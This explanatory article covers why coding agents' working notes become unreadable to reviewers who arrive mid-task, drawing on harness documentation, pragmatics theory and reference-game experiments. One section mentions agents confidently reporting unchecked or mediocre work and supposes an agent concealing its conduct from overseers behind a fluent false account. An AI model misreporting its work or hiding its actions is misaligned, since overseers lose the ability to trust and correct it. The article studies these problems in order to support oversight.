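# Keeping long-running coding agents' working notes readable to reviewers who arrive mid-task

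## What an agent's working notes are and who reads them mid-task

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code in a loop. Its working notes are the text it leaves as it goes: progress files, plans, messages between steps, code comments, and descriptions of each set of changes. The agent writes them with much of the session still available to it, but many of their readers, whether people or other agents, saw none of that session. A mid-task reviewer is one of these readers who arrives before the work is finished, to check it, redirect it or take it over. The reviewer has to act on notes that, over a long session, tend to fill with shorthand: abbreviations, labels the agent made up, and mentions of events that nobody else witnessed.

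Longer sessions and heavier reviewing loads have made this a practical problem. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model can complete runs lasting several days. Anthropic also reports that the number of changes merged into its own code each day grew more than tenfold, which led it to replace its version control system. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that coding agents' usefulness is increasingly limited by whether people can understand and trust their work, rather than by whether the agents can do it. They note that on a standard benchmark, agents' successful patches are consistently longer than the reference solutions. They also cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools; nearly half of those users did not trust the output, and two thirds said half-baked solutions left them with more debugging. The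 survey predates the current models, which write better code and work in longer sessions.

### How a long session runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply. Everything from the user's message to that reply counts as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. *How Claude Code works* gives an example for Anthropic's coding agent. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant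 source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Codex resends the accumulated history with every query, so the prompt keeps growing. The context window limits its length. This window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that the model can take into account at one time, including what it is about to write. The models that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists all have windows of one million tokens, but file contents, command output and the model's own reasoning all take up some of that space.

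When the context window is nearly full, the harness compacts the session by replacing the earlier history with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote this replacement as a summary in ordinary prose. Codex now receives a list of items, including an encrypted one that users cannot read. Bolin describes this item as preserving "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, though Anthropic warns that it may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

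That loss is hard to avoid because someone or something must choose what to keep before knowing what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes this point and separates the context window from the session log, the full record of what happened. Claude Code, for instance, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. The log can therefore still hold an explanation that has dropped out of the agent's context. If compaction keeps a label but drops the passage that explained it, the agent has to read that label without the explanation, as a newly arrived reviewer would.

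A new Claude Code session begins with an empty conversation, and unless someone resumes or copies the old session, the new one has only files to go on. Engineers sometimes restart on purpose. In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic describes clearing the context window entirely and starting a fresh agent with a handoff file that contains the previous agent's state and the next steps. The company adopted these resets because one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up work early as it neared its perceived context limit. It dropped them from a later design once a newer model had largely stopped doing this. When a reset is used, the handoff file must contain enough for the next agent to continue the work.

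AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, summarises an earlier Anthropic design of this kind. The restarted agent finds a list of features with those that pass their tests flagged, a progress file, a setup script, and a Git repository containing the code and its change history. It first checks which directory it is in and reads the progress file.

Where the notes are stored also affects who can read them. Claude Code keeps some of its notes in a folder on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's glossary for the product, sessions running in the cloud start from a fresh copy of the repository and do not read that folder. An agent that takes over in the cloud therefore gets what the previous agent committed to the repository.

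### What the agent writes and who sees it

The different kinds of text have different usual readers.

| Text | Purpose | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Working out what to do before acting or answering | The model; users get a summary or nothing |
| Messages between steps | What the agent just found and will do next | Whoever is watching the session, if the product displays them |
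| Plan or task list | Steps done and steps remaining | The agent and whoever is watching |
| Compaction summary | Continuing after the window fills | The agent |
| Progress and memory files | Carrying facts into later sessions | Later agents, and people who open the files |
| Code comments | Explaining a piece of code where it stands | Anyone who reads the code, perhaps years later |
| Commit messages | Describing one saved set of changes | Developers searching the history |
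| Pull request description | Asking others to accept changes into the shared code | Reviewers |
| Final message of a turn | Reporting back | The user who set the task |

Newcomers can rarely read an agent's reasoning text, unlike its other working notes. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting on the company's developer interface returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models return no readable reasoning by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request.

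Anthropic's recent models write short progress updates between steps for the person watching, and these seem like the natural thing for a mid-task reviewer to read. They also arrive blank by default. With the right setting, the person receives a summary, normally a sentence or two, while the model gets back the full note it wrote, so the two work from different texts. Anthropic adds that the models write fewer updates during long chains of tool calls, when a reviewer arriving late has the most to catch up on.

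Hidden reasoning does not always pass to a successor agent either. A successor built on the same model can sometimes reuse it in encrypted form if it receives the session history. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within one model family, and Anthropic's interface drops any reasoning that the new model cannot read. If a team switches models partway through a job, anything the first agent worked out but didn't write in its visible notes may be lost.

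### Three readers who arrive partway

A user who sets a task in the afternoon and comes back the next morning knows the goal, probably better than the agent does, but doesn't know what happened overnight. They have to decide whether to let the agent carry on, correct its course, stop it, or answer something it is waiting for. Making this decision is harder than acting on it, since in Claude Code a keypress interrupts the agent and the user can type a correction without stopping the work. The user may see only a final message that covers the last step, a pattern that Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns developers about. They may also have several sessions to catch up on, since Anthropic documents a Claude Code view that lists background sessions in a table and lets the user enter any of them. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) announced an automatic one-line recap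 of what happened in the meantime for people who switch away and return.

The second reader is a colleague whom the user asks for a review. She may know the codebase well but not know what the user asked for or what the agent has tried. She sees the changed code, the comments, the commit messages and the pull request description. The session log is usually on someone else's machine, and hours of command output would take too long to read for a quick review. She has to decide whether the change is sound so far and whether the agent should continue in the same direction. To do that, she needs to distinguish unfinished parts from mistakes, and she often can't do so from the code alone. For example, a function that returns a fixed value could be a placeholder or a bug.

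A successor agent has the least information and usually acts soonest. It must choose what to do next, which results to rely on, which attempts not to repeat and what to leave untouched. Unlike the colleague, it can search the whole repository in seconds and rerun the tests, but it may not be able to ask its predecessor anything. A milder version of this handover happens within a single session when an agent delegates part of the job to a subagent, a helper with its own context window. The main agent gets back a summary of the helper's work without the individual tool calls.

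### A constructed note, taken apart

The note below and the details that follow it are invented. The agent is on its fourth day of moving an online shop's payment code to a new supplier.

> B2 still red after the shim revert. Same cause as Tuesday. Leave K alone until Dana's call.

It is seventeen words long, and for the agent, with the session in its context, nothing is missing. A newcomer runs into four defects.

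"B2" stands for the second of the project's two automated builds, which runs the payment tests. "Red" is common programmers' slang for failing. "K" stands for a script that replaces the shop's access keys. Someone with the repository open can probably work out B2 from the build settings in a minute or so. K will take longer, because searching for a single letter is nearly useless.

"The shim" is a coined label. Programmers use the word for any thin layer of code that lets two incompatible pieces work together, but here it means one particular layer, which the agent wrote on Monday and removed this morning. The label is more misleading than B2, because a programmer will recognise the word and may not notice that they don't know which shim it refers to. Searching the current code will not help, and no file has ever had that name. The layer survives only in the repository's history, under whatever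 commit message the agent gave it.

The note "Same cause as Tuesday" refers to an event that a reviewer arriving mid-task did not see. On Tuesday, the agent traced a failed build to an outdated copy of a settings file. The reviewer can see what changed that day from the commits, but the agent gave its diagnosis in a message between steps, and the session has since been compacted. A reviewer with access to the log can find the diagnosis by searching it.

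The last sentence doesn't give a reason. Running the key script would cancel keys that some unfinished customer orders still depend on, and Dana, who runs operations, will decide when it is safe. A reader who doesn't know this can obey the instruction but can't tell whether it also rules out restarting the service, if a restart triggers the script. They also can't tell whether it stops applying once Dana has phoned about something else, since "call" could mean a decision or a phone conversation. Because nobody wrote the reason down, the newcomer has to ask the agent, if the session is still running, or find Dana.

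The gaps in the note cause different problems for different readers. The returning user cannot tell whether Dana is expecting to hear from them. The colleague cannot tell whether the change under review broke the build or the build was already failing. The successor agent is most likely to do damage. It may spend an hour rediscovering Tuesday's diagnosis, or it may reasonably conclude that replacing the access keys is part of the job and run the script.

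### Legibility, accuracy and concealment

Legibility is how well a specific reader can understand a text. We have to specify the reader because the agent fully understands the constructed note, while the colleague finds it almost useless.

A readable note can still be false. Suppose the agent had written that the second build still fails because it loads an outdated settings file. Anyone on the team could understand that sentence, but it could be wrong if the agent had assumed the cause without checking. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when its quality is plainly mediocre. The company's guidance for Claude Fable 5 has separate instructions for clarity and accuracy. One is to spell out terms and drop labels the model made up while working. The other is to check each claim of progress against a tool result before reporting it.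 A developer who adopted only the first could get clear reports of work the agent hadn't done.

A note has to be clear before a reviewer can check whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's judgement of an agent's output and the true verdict on it, and they note that this judgement presupposes that the person can understand the output. Clear notes are worth having even from an agent that is sometimes wrong, because they give the reviewer definite claims to test.

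Deliberate concealment is a separate problem. An agent trying to mislead its overseers would do better with a fluent, complete and false account than with "B2 still red", which invites questions. Asking agents to spell out their terms doesn't prevent this. Detecting it takes other methods, such as comparing the agent's reports with the log of what it did. Withheld reasoning text isn't a sign of concealment by the agent either, since the companies decide what their interfaces return, and Anthropic says its reason is to prevent misuse. The agent in the constructed note used shorthand because it had been using those words for days and they had worked every time.

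## Theory: why shorthand builds up and why its writer does not notice

People who work closely together often write to each other in shorthand much like the agent's. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have studied why for decades, mostly in two-person conversations, and their theories explain well how notes become unreadable to someone who wasn't there. It is much less certain whether a language model writes shorthand for the same reasons.

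### What the writer takes the reader to know

Common ground is what writer and reader both know and know that they share. Clark (2025) explains in *Common Ground* why the second condition matters. If Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon, each must expect the meeting and also assume that they both expect it and both recognise this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives another example. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither can count on the other knowing, as he could if she had written to them jointly.

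Clark distinguishes two sources of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, so two paediatricians can use medical terms with each other the first time they meet. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people shared. In the constructed note, almost any programmer can read "red", because it relies on what programmers in general know. "The shim" and "Tuesday" rely on the reader having been there. When two colleagues shorten a phrase, both can follow it, but an agent working alone overnight may create labels that nobody else understands.

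In conversation, people catch mistaken assumptions quickly. Listeners say "uh-huh" or ask "What?", and speakers wait for such a sign before they treat a point as shared. Clark calls this grounding, and he notes that newspaper reporters have to do without it. They must imagine what kind of person will read the report and infer what they have in common with that reader. An agent writing a progress file has the same problem, often with less idea of who its readers will be.

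A writer who gets no feedback can easily be wrong about the common ground. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines what a speaker presupposes, in the simplest case, as what the speaker believes to be common belief. That belief can be false, and then the speaker presupposes things that the others don't know. We can apply this to language models' notes without settling whether the models have beliefs. The phrase "the shim revert" is clear only to a reader who already knows which shim is meant, and a reviewer who arrives mid-task doesn't.

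Readers can repair some of these failures themselves. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. A listener who didn't know that Alice had a sister accepts that she does, an adjustment that philosophers call accommodation. The newcomer reading the constructed note can likewise accept that there was a shim and that somebody removed it, but they still won't know what the shim did or whether they should put it back. Accommodation may make the problem harder to spot, because the reader gets through the sentence without feeling that anything is missing.

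### Brevity and clarity

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he broke cooperation down into maxims. Under the two maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Under the maxims of manner, they should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Whether a note meets these maxims depends on who reads it, as its legibility does. The constructed note satisfies them for the agent but breaks several for a newcomer. Grice recognised that maxims can clash, and here brevity clashes with clarity. He also doubted whether speakers need the maxim against saying too much, because extra information might merely waste time, though he allowed that it could confuse people by raising side issues. For working notes, saying too little seems riskier than saying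 too much, because a reader can skip a definition they don't need but can't supply one that is missing.

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed in 1935 that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. He explained this by a principle of least effort. Speakers want short words, but if every word were short, many would sound alike and listeners would confuse them. The best compromise is to give the short forms to the things people mention most.

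*Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort* (Kanwal, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation on 124 people. The participants learned names for two alien plants, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. The plants had different long names, "zopekil" and "zopudon", but shared the short name "zop". In one version of the task, participants sent names to a partner, who picked the plant. Each letter took 1.2 seconds to send, and there was a bonus for being both fast and accurate. Most pairs settled on "zop" for the common plant and kept the long name for the rare one, as Zipf would have predicted.

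The other versions are more relevant to working notes. When participants had to be quick but had no partner, most of them used "zop" for both plants, so a reader could not have known which plant they meant. When they had no partner and no reason to hurry, they tended to avoid the ambiguous name. In this experiment, then, the absence of a reader did not produce shorthand unless speed was also rewarded. If the same holds for coding agents, pressure towards short output matters more than whether anyone answers their notes.

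The partnerless players were not efficient in the sense Levshina (2026) uses in *Communicative efficiency and semantics*. She argues that efficiency means a low ratio of costs to benefits, so someone who saves effort but fails to communicate is not efficient. She also describes shortening that works. People on home-brewing forums write "bottle" without adding "beer" because everyone there knows what they are bottling. The same shortcut would puzzle a visitor from another forum.

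### A formula for the writer's choice

Cognitive scientists combine these ideas in the rational speech act model, which treats a speaker as someone who weighs the chance of being understood against the effort of speaking. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the basic version. With the context written in explicitly, it is:

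S(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log L(m | u, C) − cost(u)])

The symbols have the following meanings.

- m is the meaning that the writer wants to convey, and u is an expression the writer could use for it.
- S(u | m) is the probability that the writer chooses u to convey m.
- C is the context, which here means everything the reader has available for working out what u refers to.
- L(m | u, C) is the probability that a reader in context C recovers m from u. Its logarithm is zero if the reader is certain to understand and falls without limit as the chance of understanding approaches zero.
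- cost(u) is the effort of producing u, which grows with its length.
- α is how consistently the writer picks the best option. At zero the writer picks at random, and at high values the writer nearly always takes the expression with the best score.
- exp and ∝ turn scores into probabilities. We raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total for all the available expressions.

Scontras and colleagues illustrate the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick out the blue circle using only one word. "Blue" fits two of the objects, so a literal-minded listener has a one in two chance of choosing correctly. "Circle" fits only one. If both words take equal effort and α is 1, the model predicts that the speaker will say "circle" twice as often as "blue". If the blue square is hidden from the speaker but not from the listener, the speaker sees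 only one object that fits each word. The model then predicts that the speaker will use the two words equally often, even though the listener still sees two blue objects.

A writer of working notes can make the same error about the shim. To apply the formula with invented numbers, suppose that "the shim" takes 2 tokens and a full description takes 12, that each token carries a penalty of 0.1, and that α is 4. The agent's context contains only one shim, so either expression would identify it. The newcomer can find five such layers in the repository's history, so a newcomer who reads "the shim" has a one in five chance of guessing which one the agent means.

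| Expression | Chance of being understood in the agent's context | Chance the agent uses it, going by its own context | Chance of being understood in the newcomer's context | Chance the agent uses it, going by the newcomer's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The shim" | 100% | 98% | 20% | 8% |
| Full description | 100% | 2% | 100% | 92% |

An agent that goes by its own context will get through to the newcomer about 21% of the time, compared with about 94% for one that goes by the newcomer's context. The two agents differ only in C, not in how much they value being understood or using few words. Choosing more carefully, with a higher α, doesn't help the first agent. It would use the label 73% of the time at an α of 1, and even more often at an α of 4. An agent with the right C would almost never use a label like "K", however short, because the newcomer may be unable to connect it with anything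 and its chance of being understood is close to zero.

People don't usually ignore the other person's context. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) reports that earlier results fit best if people give roughly equal weight to their own perspective and their partner's. In the paper's own experiment, speakers described objects on a grid to a partner. When some cells were covered on the speaker's side, so that the partner might see extra objects, speakers gave more informative descriptions without being asked. The paper concludes that people put effort into taking another's perspective when they expect it to be worthwhile. The purely self-centred writer in the table is therefore an extreme case. But the covered cells were in plain view and reminded speakers that their partner saw something different, while a progress file has no such reminder of what its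 reader is missing.

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) adds a theory of how meanings change during an interaction. On this theory, people have general expectations about how anyone will understand a word, and on top of these they learn what it means with a particular partner. With a stranger, they fall back on the general expectations. This fits experiments in which people shorten their descriptions of odd shapes for a familiar partner and lengthen them again for a new one. An agent whose notes puzzle a newcomer has picked up meanings during the session and keeps using them, instead of falling back on the general ones, with a reader who knows only those.

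### What a label costs and saves

Labels can still be useful. Suppose an agent mentions something 60 times over a long job. If a full description takes 12 tokens and a label takes 2, the label saves 10 tokens each time and 600 in total. Defining the label once takes 30 tokens, which the first three mentions make up for, so the net saving is 570.

Leaving out the definition saves only 30 more tokens. A successor agent that opens even one file to find out what the label means will probably read more than that, and so will the next newcomer. If it guesses instead, the harm could be much greater, as with the key script in the constructed note. Undefined labels are therefore the ones that cause trouble. The definition must be somewhere the newcomer will look, since a reviewer who opens Thursday's progress file won't see a definition in Monday's commit message. But the agent could repeat the definition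 in ten files and still save 300 tokens.

Abbreviating an ordinary word, however, doesn't always save tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, typically builds its vocabulary by joining strings that often occur together in a large sample of text. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens even if they are long, while an unusual abbreviation can be split into several. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) gives an example of a tokenizer that splits "tqdm", the name of a progress-bar library, into three tokens but has a single token for a whole line of code that imports another library.

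Abbreviations can take more tokens than the words they replace, but we can't assume that they usually do. Haupt (2026), in *Ideas for an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, argues that models use fewer tokens for common words than for the abbreviations programmers like. Haupt's example is "fn", which marks a function in Rust, but the paper gives no token counts. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, repeats the claim about "fn" but relies on Haupt for it. If a tokenizer has both "fn" and "function" as single tokens, the abbreviation doesn't change the token count.

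Ustynov also measured how abbreviations affect a model's reading. He wrote the same 200 events from an online shop's log in several formats and asked a Claude model five diagnostic questions about each version. Abbreviating the codes made the file 17% smaller than the plain-language version, but the session used 67% more tokens and took seven minutes instead of about a minute and a half. The model answered every question correctly in both formats. It used some of the extra tokens to work out the abbreviations, and its output mentioned undefined service codes even though the file began with a header explaining its layout.

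That result fits the argument about undefined labels, but it is weak evidence. Ustynov ran one session per format, so some of the difference could be chance. Another version of the log that kept the full names and changed only the layout still used 27% more tokens than the plain-language one, so abbreviation can't explain the whole increase.

### Why a language model might write this way

Four mechanisms in language models may contribute to unreadable notes. Each starts from something well established, but its role in producing such notes is still conjecture.

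The simplest explanation is imitation. A language model generates each token from the text already in its context window, which is known to make it likely to reuse names and phrasings from that text. Shorthand in working notes may build up this way, with each use of a label making the next more likely, but this is a conjecture. After sixty mentions, the context may contain 59 uses of the label alone and one with an explanation. Something similar may happen to people. In the experiment with the alien plants, about a third of the participants who had both a partner and a reward for speed ended up with a poor naming scheme. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that pairs keep using a name once they have started because switching is difficult.

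Compaction is known to lose detail. It plausibly loses definitions more readily than labels, though this is conjecture. A label appears throughout the recent part of a session, while its definition may appear only once, near the beginning. The model writing the summary can still see the definition, so it can easily understand a summary that omits it. If asked later to explain the label, the agent may guess unless it searches the session log.

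Training may also reward short output. Developers can subtract from a model's score for every token it produces, and people who rate answers may prefer concise ones. It is established that such training can shorten a model's output, but it is a conjecture that it causes shorthand in notes. The conjecture is reasonable because, in the alien-plant experiment, the players who used "zop" for everything were those who were rewarded for speed and had no reader. A length penalty raises cost(u) and does not correct C. It would encourage an agent to replace a 12-token description with a 2-token label, but would give it no reason to abbreviate a word that is already a single token.

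The last possible cause is the grader, the person or model that scores outputs during training. Training is known to push a model towards whatever its graders score highly. A grader who has read the task description, and perhaps the whole session, can fill in what a note leaves out, and so may give full marks to a note that a newcomer couldn't follow. Training would then teach the model to write for readers who have the grader's context. This reasoning is straightforward, but applying it to the notes of any deployed agent is conjecture.

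These mechanisms would leave different traces. If imitation is the cause, notes should start out readable and get worse as the session goes on, and starting the agent with spelled-out names should delay the decline. If compaction is the cause, labels should lose their explanations abruptly, at the points where the harness replaced the history. A habit that comes from training should be visible in the agent's first note. More than one mechanism could operate in the same session.

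### The curse of knowledge

People who know something often find it hard to judge how things look to someone who doesn't. This curse of knowledge may explain why the writer doesn't notice the problem. It differs from least effort, which could apply to a writer who knows the reader will struggle and saves the effort anyway. In the formula, that writer has the right C but gives heavy weight to saving words, while a writer under the curse has the wrong C and expects to be understood, like the people in tapping experiments who overestimate how many listeners will recognise the tune they are tapping.

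Relaxing a length limit should reduce shorthand caused by least effort. It may do little about shorthand caused by the curse of knowledge, because a writer who thinks the notes are already clear won't use the extra space. An instruction to write clearly may do little for the same reason, unless it makes the writer check what information the reader has.

The hypothesis may not carry over to a language model. People have difficulty partly because they can't easily recall what it was like not to know something. A model with the whole session in its context window doesn't have to recall anything. It could find the place where it first used "the shim", see that the explanation was in a message the reviewer never received, and add a definition. But having the whole session in context could also make the problem worse, because everything in it can influence the next word the model writes, and nothing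 in the text marks who has seen which part.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers gave models the full state of a fictional scene and asked them to write lines for a character who knew only part of it. Most models could correctly state what the character knew when asked directly, but when they spoke as the character, they used information the character didn't have. Similarly, a coding agent may be able to list what a newcomer doesn't know when asked, yet still write "same cause as Tuesday" in its notes.

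The two failures differ slightly, since a role-playing model gives a speaker too much knowledge, while a note-writing agent assumes its reader knows too much. The researchers also suggest a cause that wouldn't apply to working notes: fiction often tells readers what the characters failed to notice, so models have seen a lot of text written with full knowledge of the scene.

Some proprietary models kept to the boundary, which suggests that models can learn to do so. Even the open models that came closest didn't carry the skill from one prompt format to another. For one of them, Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene's facts moved the result from 0 to 62 percentage points. A coding agent that writes clear notes in one kind of file might therefore not do so in another.

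The most reliable remedy in that study was to keep the hidden information out of the model's input. An agent can't write its notes that way, because the notes are about the session. But a second model can read the notes without the session, and it will have access to Tuesday's diagnosis only if the agent wrote it down.

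## Laboratory experiments with people: partners, overhearers and new arrivals

Since the 1960s, psychologists have watched pairs of people develop shorthand in the laboratory. Later experiments added a third person who had missed some or all of the conversation, which is roughly the position of a reviewer who arrives mid-task. Most of these studies use the repeated reference game. Two people have the same set of odd shapes but can't see each other's. One, the director, describes a shape, and the other, the matcher, has to find it. They go through the set several times, so the director describes each shape repeatedly, much as an agent keeps mentioning the same bug over a long job.

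### How partners shorten their descriptions

The method goes back to Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who in 1964 had pairs describe unfamiliar images to each other. One pair first described an image as an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". Atkinson, Mills and Smith report in *Social Group Effects on the Emergence of Communicative Conventions and Language Complexity* that the pair shortened this to "inverted martini glass", then "martini glass", and finally "martini".

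In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured the change more closely. Eight pairs of Stanford students arranged 12 figures made from tangrams, a Chinese puzzle, in six rounds over about 25 minutes. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first round and the second. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

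The matchers helped produce these short names. They asked for more description on 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the last. In most late exchanges, the director gave a name and the matcher said "okay". By then the matcher had shown several times that the name worked.

People might also use fewer words because they are tired of the task. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* rules this out as the whole explanation. In that 2025 experiment, five shapes came up in every round and five others came up only once each. Participants used fewer words specifically for the shapes they had already discussed.

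The 1986 pairs were speaking, but working notes are written. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) analysed 83 pairs who played the game in a chat window. Descriptions got shorter there too, and directors tended to drop whole phrases at once. Between the first round and the last, they cut more than 90% of their pronouns, conjunctions and articles but only 59% of their nouns. By the end, they usually wrote a bare name without the details that had once explained it.

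Only 57% of the words in the final labels had appeared in the first description of the same shape. Some of the rest were synonyms, and others came in later, as when one pair began saying "portrait" in the third round. A newcomer who searches the session log for a label's first use may therefore find a message written for readers who already knew what the label referred to, because the full explanation came earlier and used other words.

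### What happens without feedback

Directors in the chat experiment could see which shape the matcher had picked. They shortened their description of a shape more if the matcher had got it right the last time, and the adjustment was specific to that shape. The share of matchers who wrote at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that speakers can treat such silence as agreement because a listener who could object but lets the conversation continue has, in effect, accepted what the speaker said. This inference fails when the user is asleep while the agent works.

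In two accounts of Krauss and Weinheimer's work, speakers need some evidence that the listener is keeping up before they shorten their descriptions, but the accounts differ on how much. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that in the 1964 study, people shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could speak in return. Hawkins and colleagues, in *From partners to populations*, describe a 1966 study in which speakers shortened their descriptions for a silent listener if they got some sign that the listener was choosing correctly. When the signs indicated repeated errors, the descriptions stayed long.

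In 1992, Hupet and Chantraine asked people to describe the same shapes repeatedly with no listener present. Some participants believed that the same person would later receive every description, and others believed that each would go to someone new. The descriptions didn't get shorter in either case, and Hawkins and colleagues note that some grew longer.

Of all these experiments, this one most resembles writing a progress file. People who wrote repeatedly for an absent reader didn't drift into shorthand, which makes it harder to explain agents' shorthand by analogy with people. Studies of people can't tell us whether a coding agent that uses shorthand is treating its notes as part of a conversation with a partner who has followed everything, or responding to something that has no counterpart in the experiment, such as a training penalty on length.

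An agent may also be writing partly for itself. In 1989, Fussell and Krauss compared descriptions people wrote for others with those they wrote for their own later use. According to Atkinson and colleagues' summary, the descriptions for others were longer and more literal, and people new to the task found them easier to match to the right shape. A writer might describe a figure to someone else as a rectangle with curves attached by diagonal lines, but write "spider" as a private reminder. The labels partners settle on by the end of a reference game are at least as short as these private reminders.

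A progress file has to work for both the agent, which will reread it after compaction, and a reviewer, who may open it at any time. Fussell and Krauss's participants changed their writing to suit the intended reader. The role-playing experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that a model does the same when someone tells it who will read its notes.

### People who only listen

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, tested whether hearing a whole conversation is enough to understand it. Overhearers heard the same words as the addressees and did the same task of matching figures to the speaker's descriptions, but they couldn't take part in the conversation, and they matched the figures less accurately. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) attributes the difference to grounding, because only addressees could settle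 with the speaker what a description meant.

A director stops explaining when the matcher has understood, which may be too early for someone else in the room. A session log can have the same problem. If the user answered the agent's question about a settings file with "yes, that one", the agent had no reason to spell out which file it was, and a colleague who reads the exchange later may not be able to tell. Unlike a listener, though, a reviewer can reread the log, search it, or open the files it mentions.

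Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers understood descriptions from a dialogue better than those from one speaker alone. According to *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, a follow-up study traced the benefit to the variety of perspectives in a dialogue. Two people tend to describe a shape in more than one way, so a listener who can't see a skater in it may still recognise two outstretched arms. Working notes are mostly monologue, so the agent has to supply the second description itself. For example, "K, the script that replaces the shop's access keys" gives a newcomer two ways to find the right file.

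Atkinson and colleagues compared ten pairs with ten groups of three who played a typed version of the game. The groups of three began with longer and more literal descriptions, but the difference didn't last. People who had seen none of the games were no better at matching labels to shapes when the labels came from the larger groups, even though those labels had to satisfy more people. Labels from groups whose members had shared less information were no easier to match either. Earlier studies with drawings had found that symbols developed in groups were easier for outsiders to guess, so the result may depend on the medium. For written notes, though, a second person who has followed the whole job is probably a poor judge of whether a newcomer could understand them.

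Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, conclude that people who took no part in a reference game can interpret the labels that came out of it. This is compatible with Schober and Clark's result, since they found only that overhearers did worse than addressees. It also fits the kind of label these games produce: "ice skater" still resembles the shape it names, and the outsider has only a small set of shapes to choose from. A reviewer who comes across "K" has no resemblance to go on and a whole repository to search. Descriptive labels like "the settings-file bug" are closer to the laboratory case, and a newcomer could probably guess many of them. A successor agent may be worse at guessing than a person, since Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found that models did much worse than people when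 the relevant context was missing.

### A partner who arrives halfway

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports the experiment that most resembles a mid-task arrival, run with 96 students in groups of three. The director played six rounds with one matcher and then six more with another, using the same 12 figures. The experiment varied where the second matcher spent the first six rounds.

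| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with the first matcher | Words per figure, first round with the second matcher | Length of that first round | Figures the director introduced as already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director, seeing the figures and hearing everything | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 seconds | 86% |
| Saw the figures and heard everything by video in the next room | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 seconds | 50% |
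| Sat behind the director, hearing everything but unable to see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 seconds | 18% |
| Did something else in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 seconds | 10% |

The last column counts openings such as "the stair climber" or "stair climber", which presuppose that the listener knows the figure. Directors mostly went back to phrases like "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs" when speaking to someone who had been in another room.

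Directors clearly noticed who was new and adjusted to them. The adjustment worked, because the error rate stayed at about 2% and didn't vary reliably with where the second matcher had been. The first round with a completely new matcher took about four times as long as the last round with the old one, but by their sixth round the new pair needed only 40 seconds. A newcomer can therefore catch up fully if the speaker knows they are new and they can ask questions. When a reviewer reads a progress file after the agent has stopped, the agent may not have known that the reader would be new, and the reviewer may not be able to ask it questions.

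The third row is the most surprising. Directors used more words with these matchers, who had heard every description, than with people who had heard nothing. I would not conclude much from that gap alone, because there were eight groups in each condition and no reliable difference in time.

The safer conclusion is that the newcomer gained no advantage from hearing the words without seeing what they referred to. A reviewer who has read all the agent's messages but none of the files or test results it was discussing may likewise have no advantage.

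The matchers in the first two rows had the same information, and the directors knew it, but the directors still explained more to those who had watched by video. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue that people are surer of what they share with someone who was visibly present and paying attention. The video groups came from a different university, but that probably doesn't account for the difference, because they had performed like the other groups before the switch.

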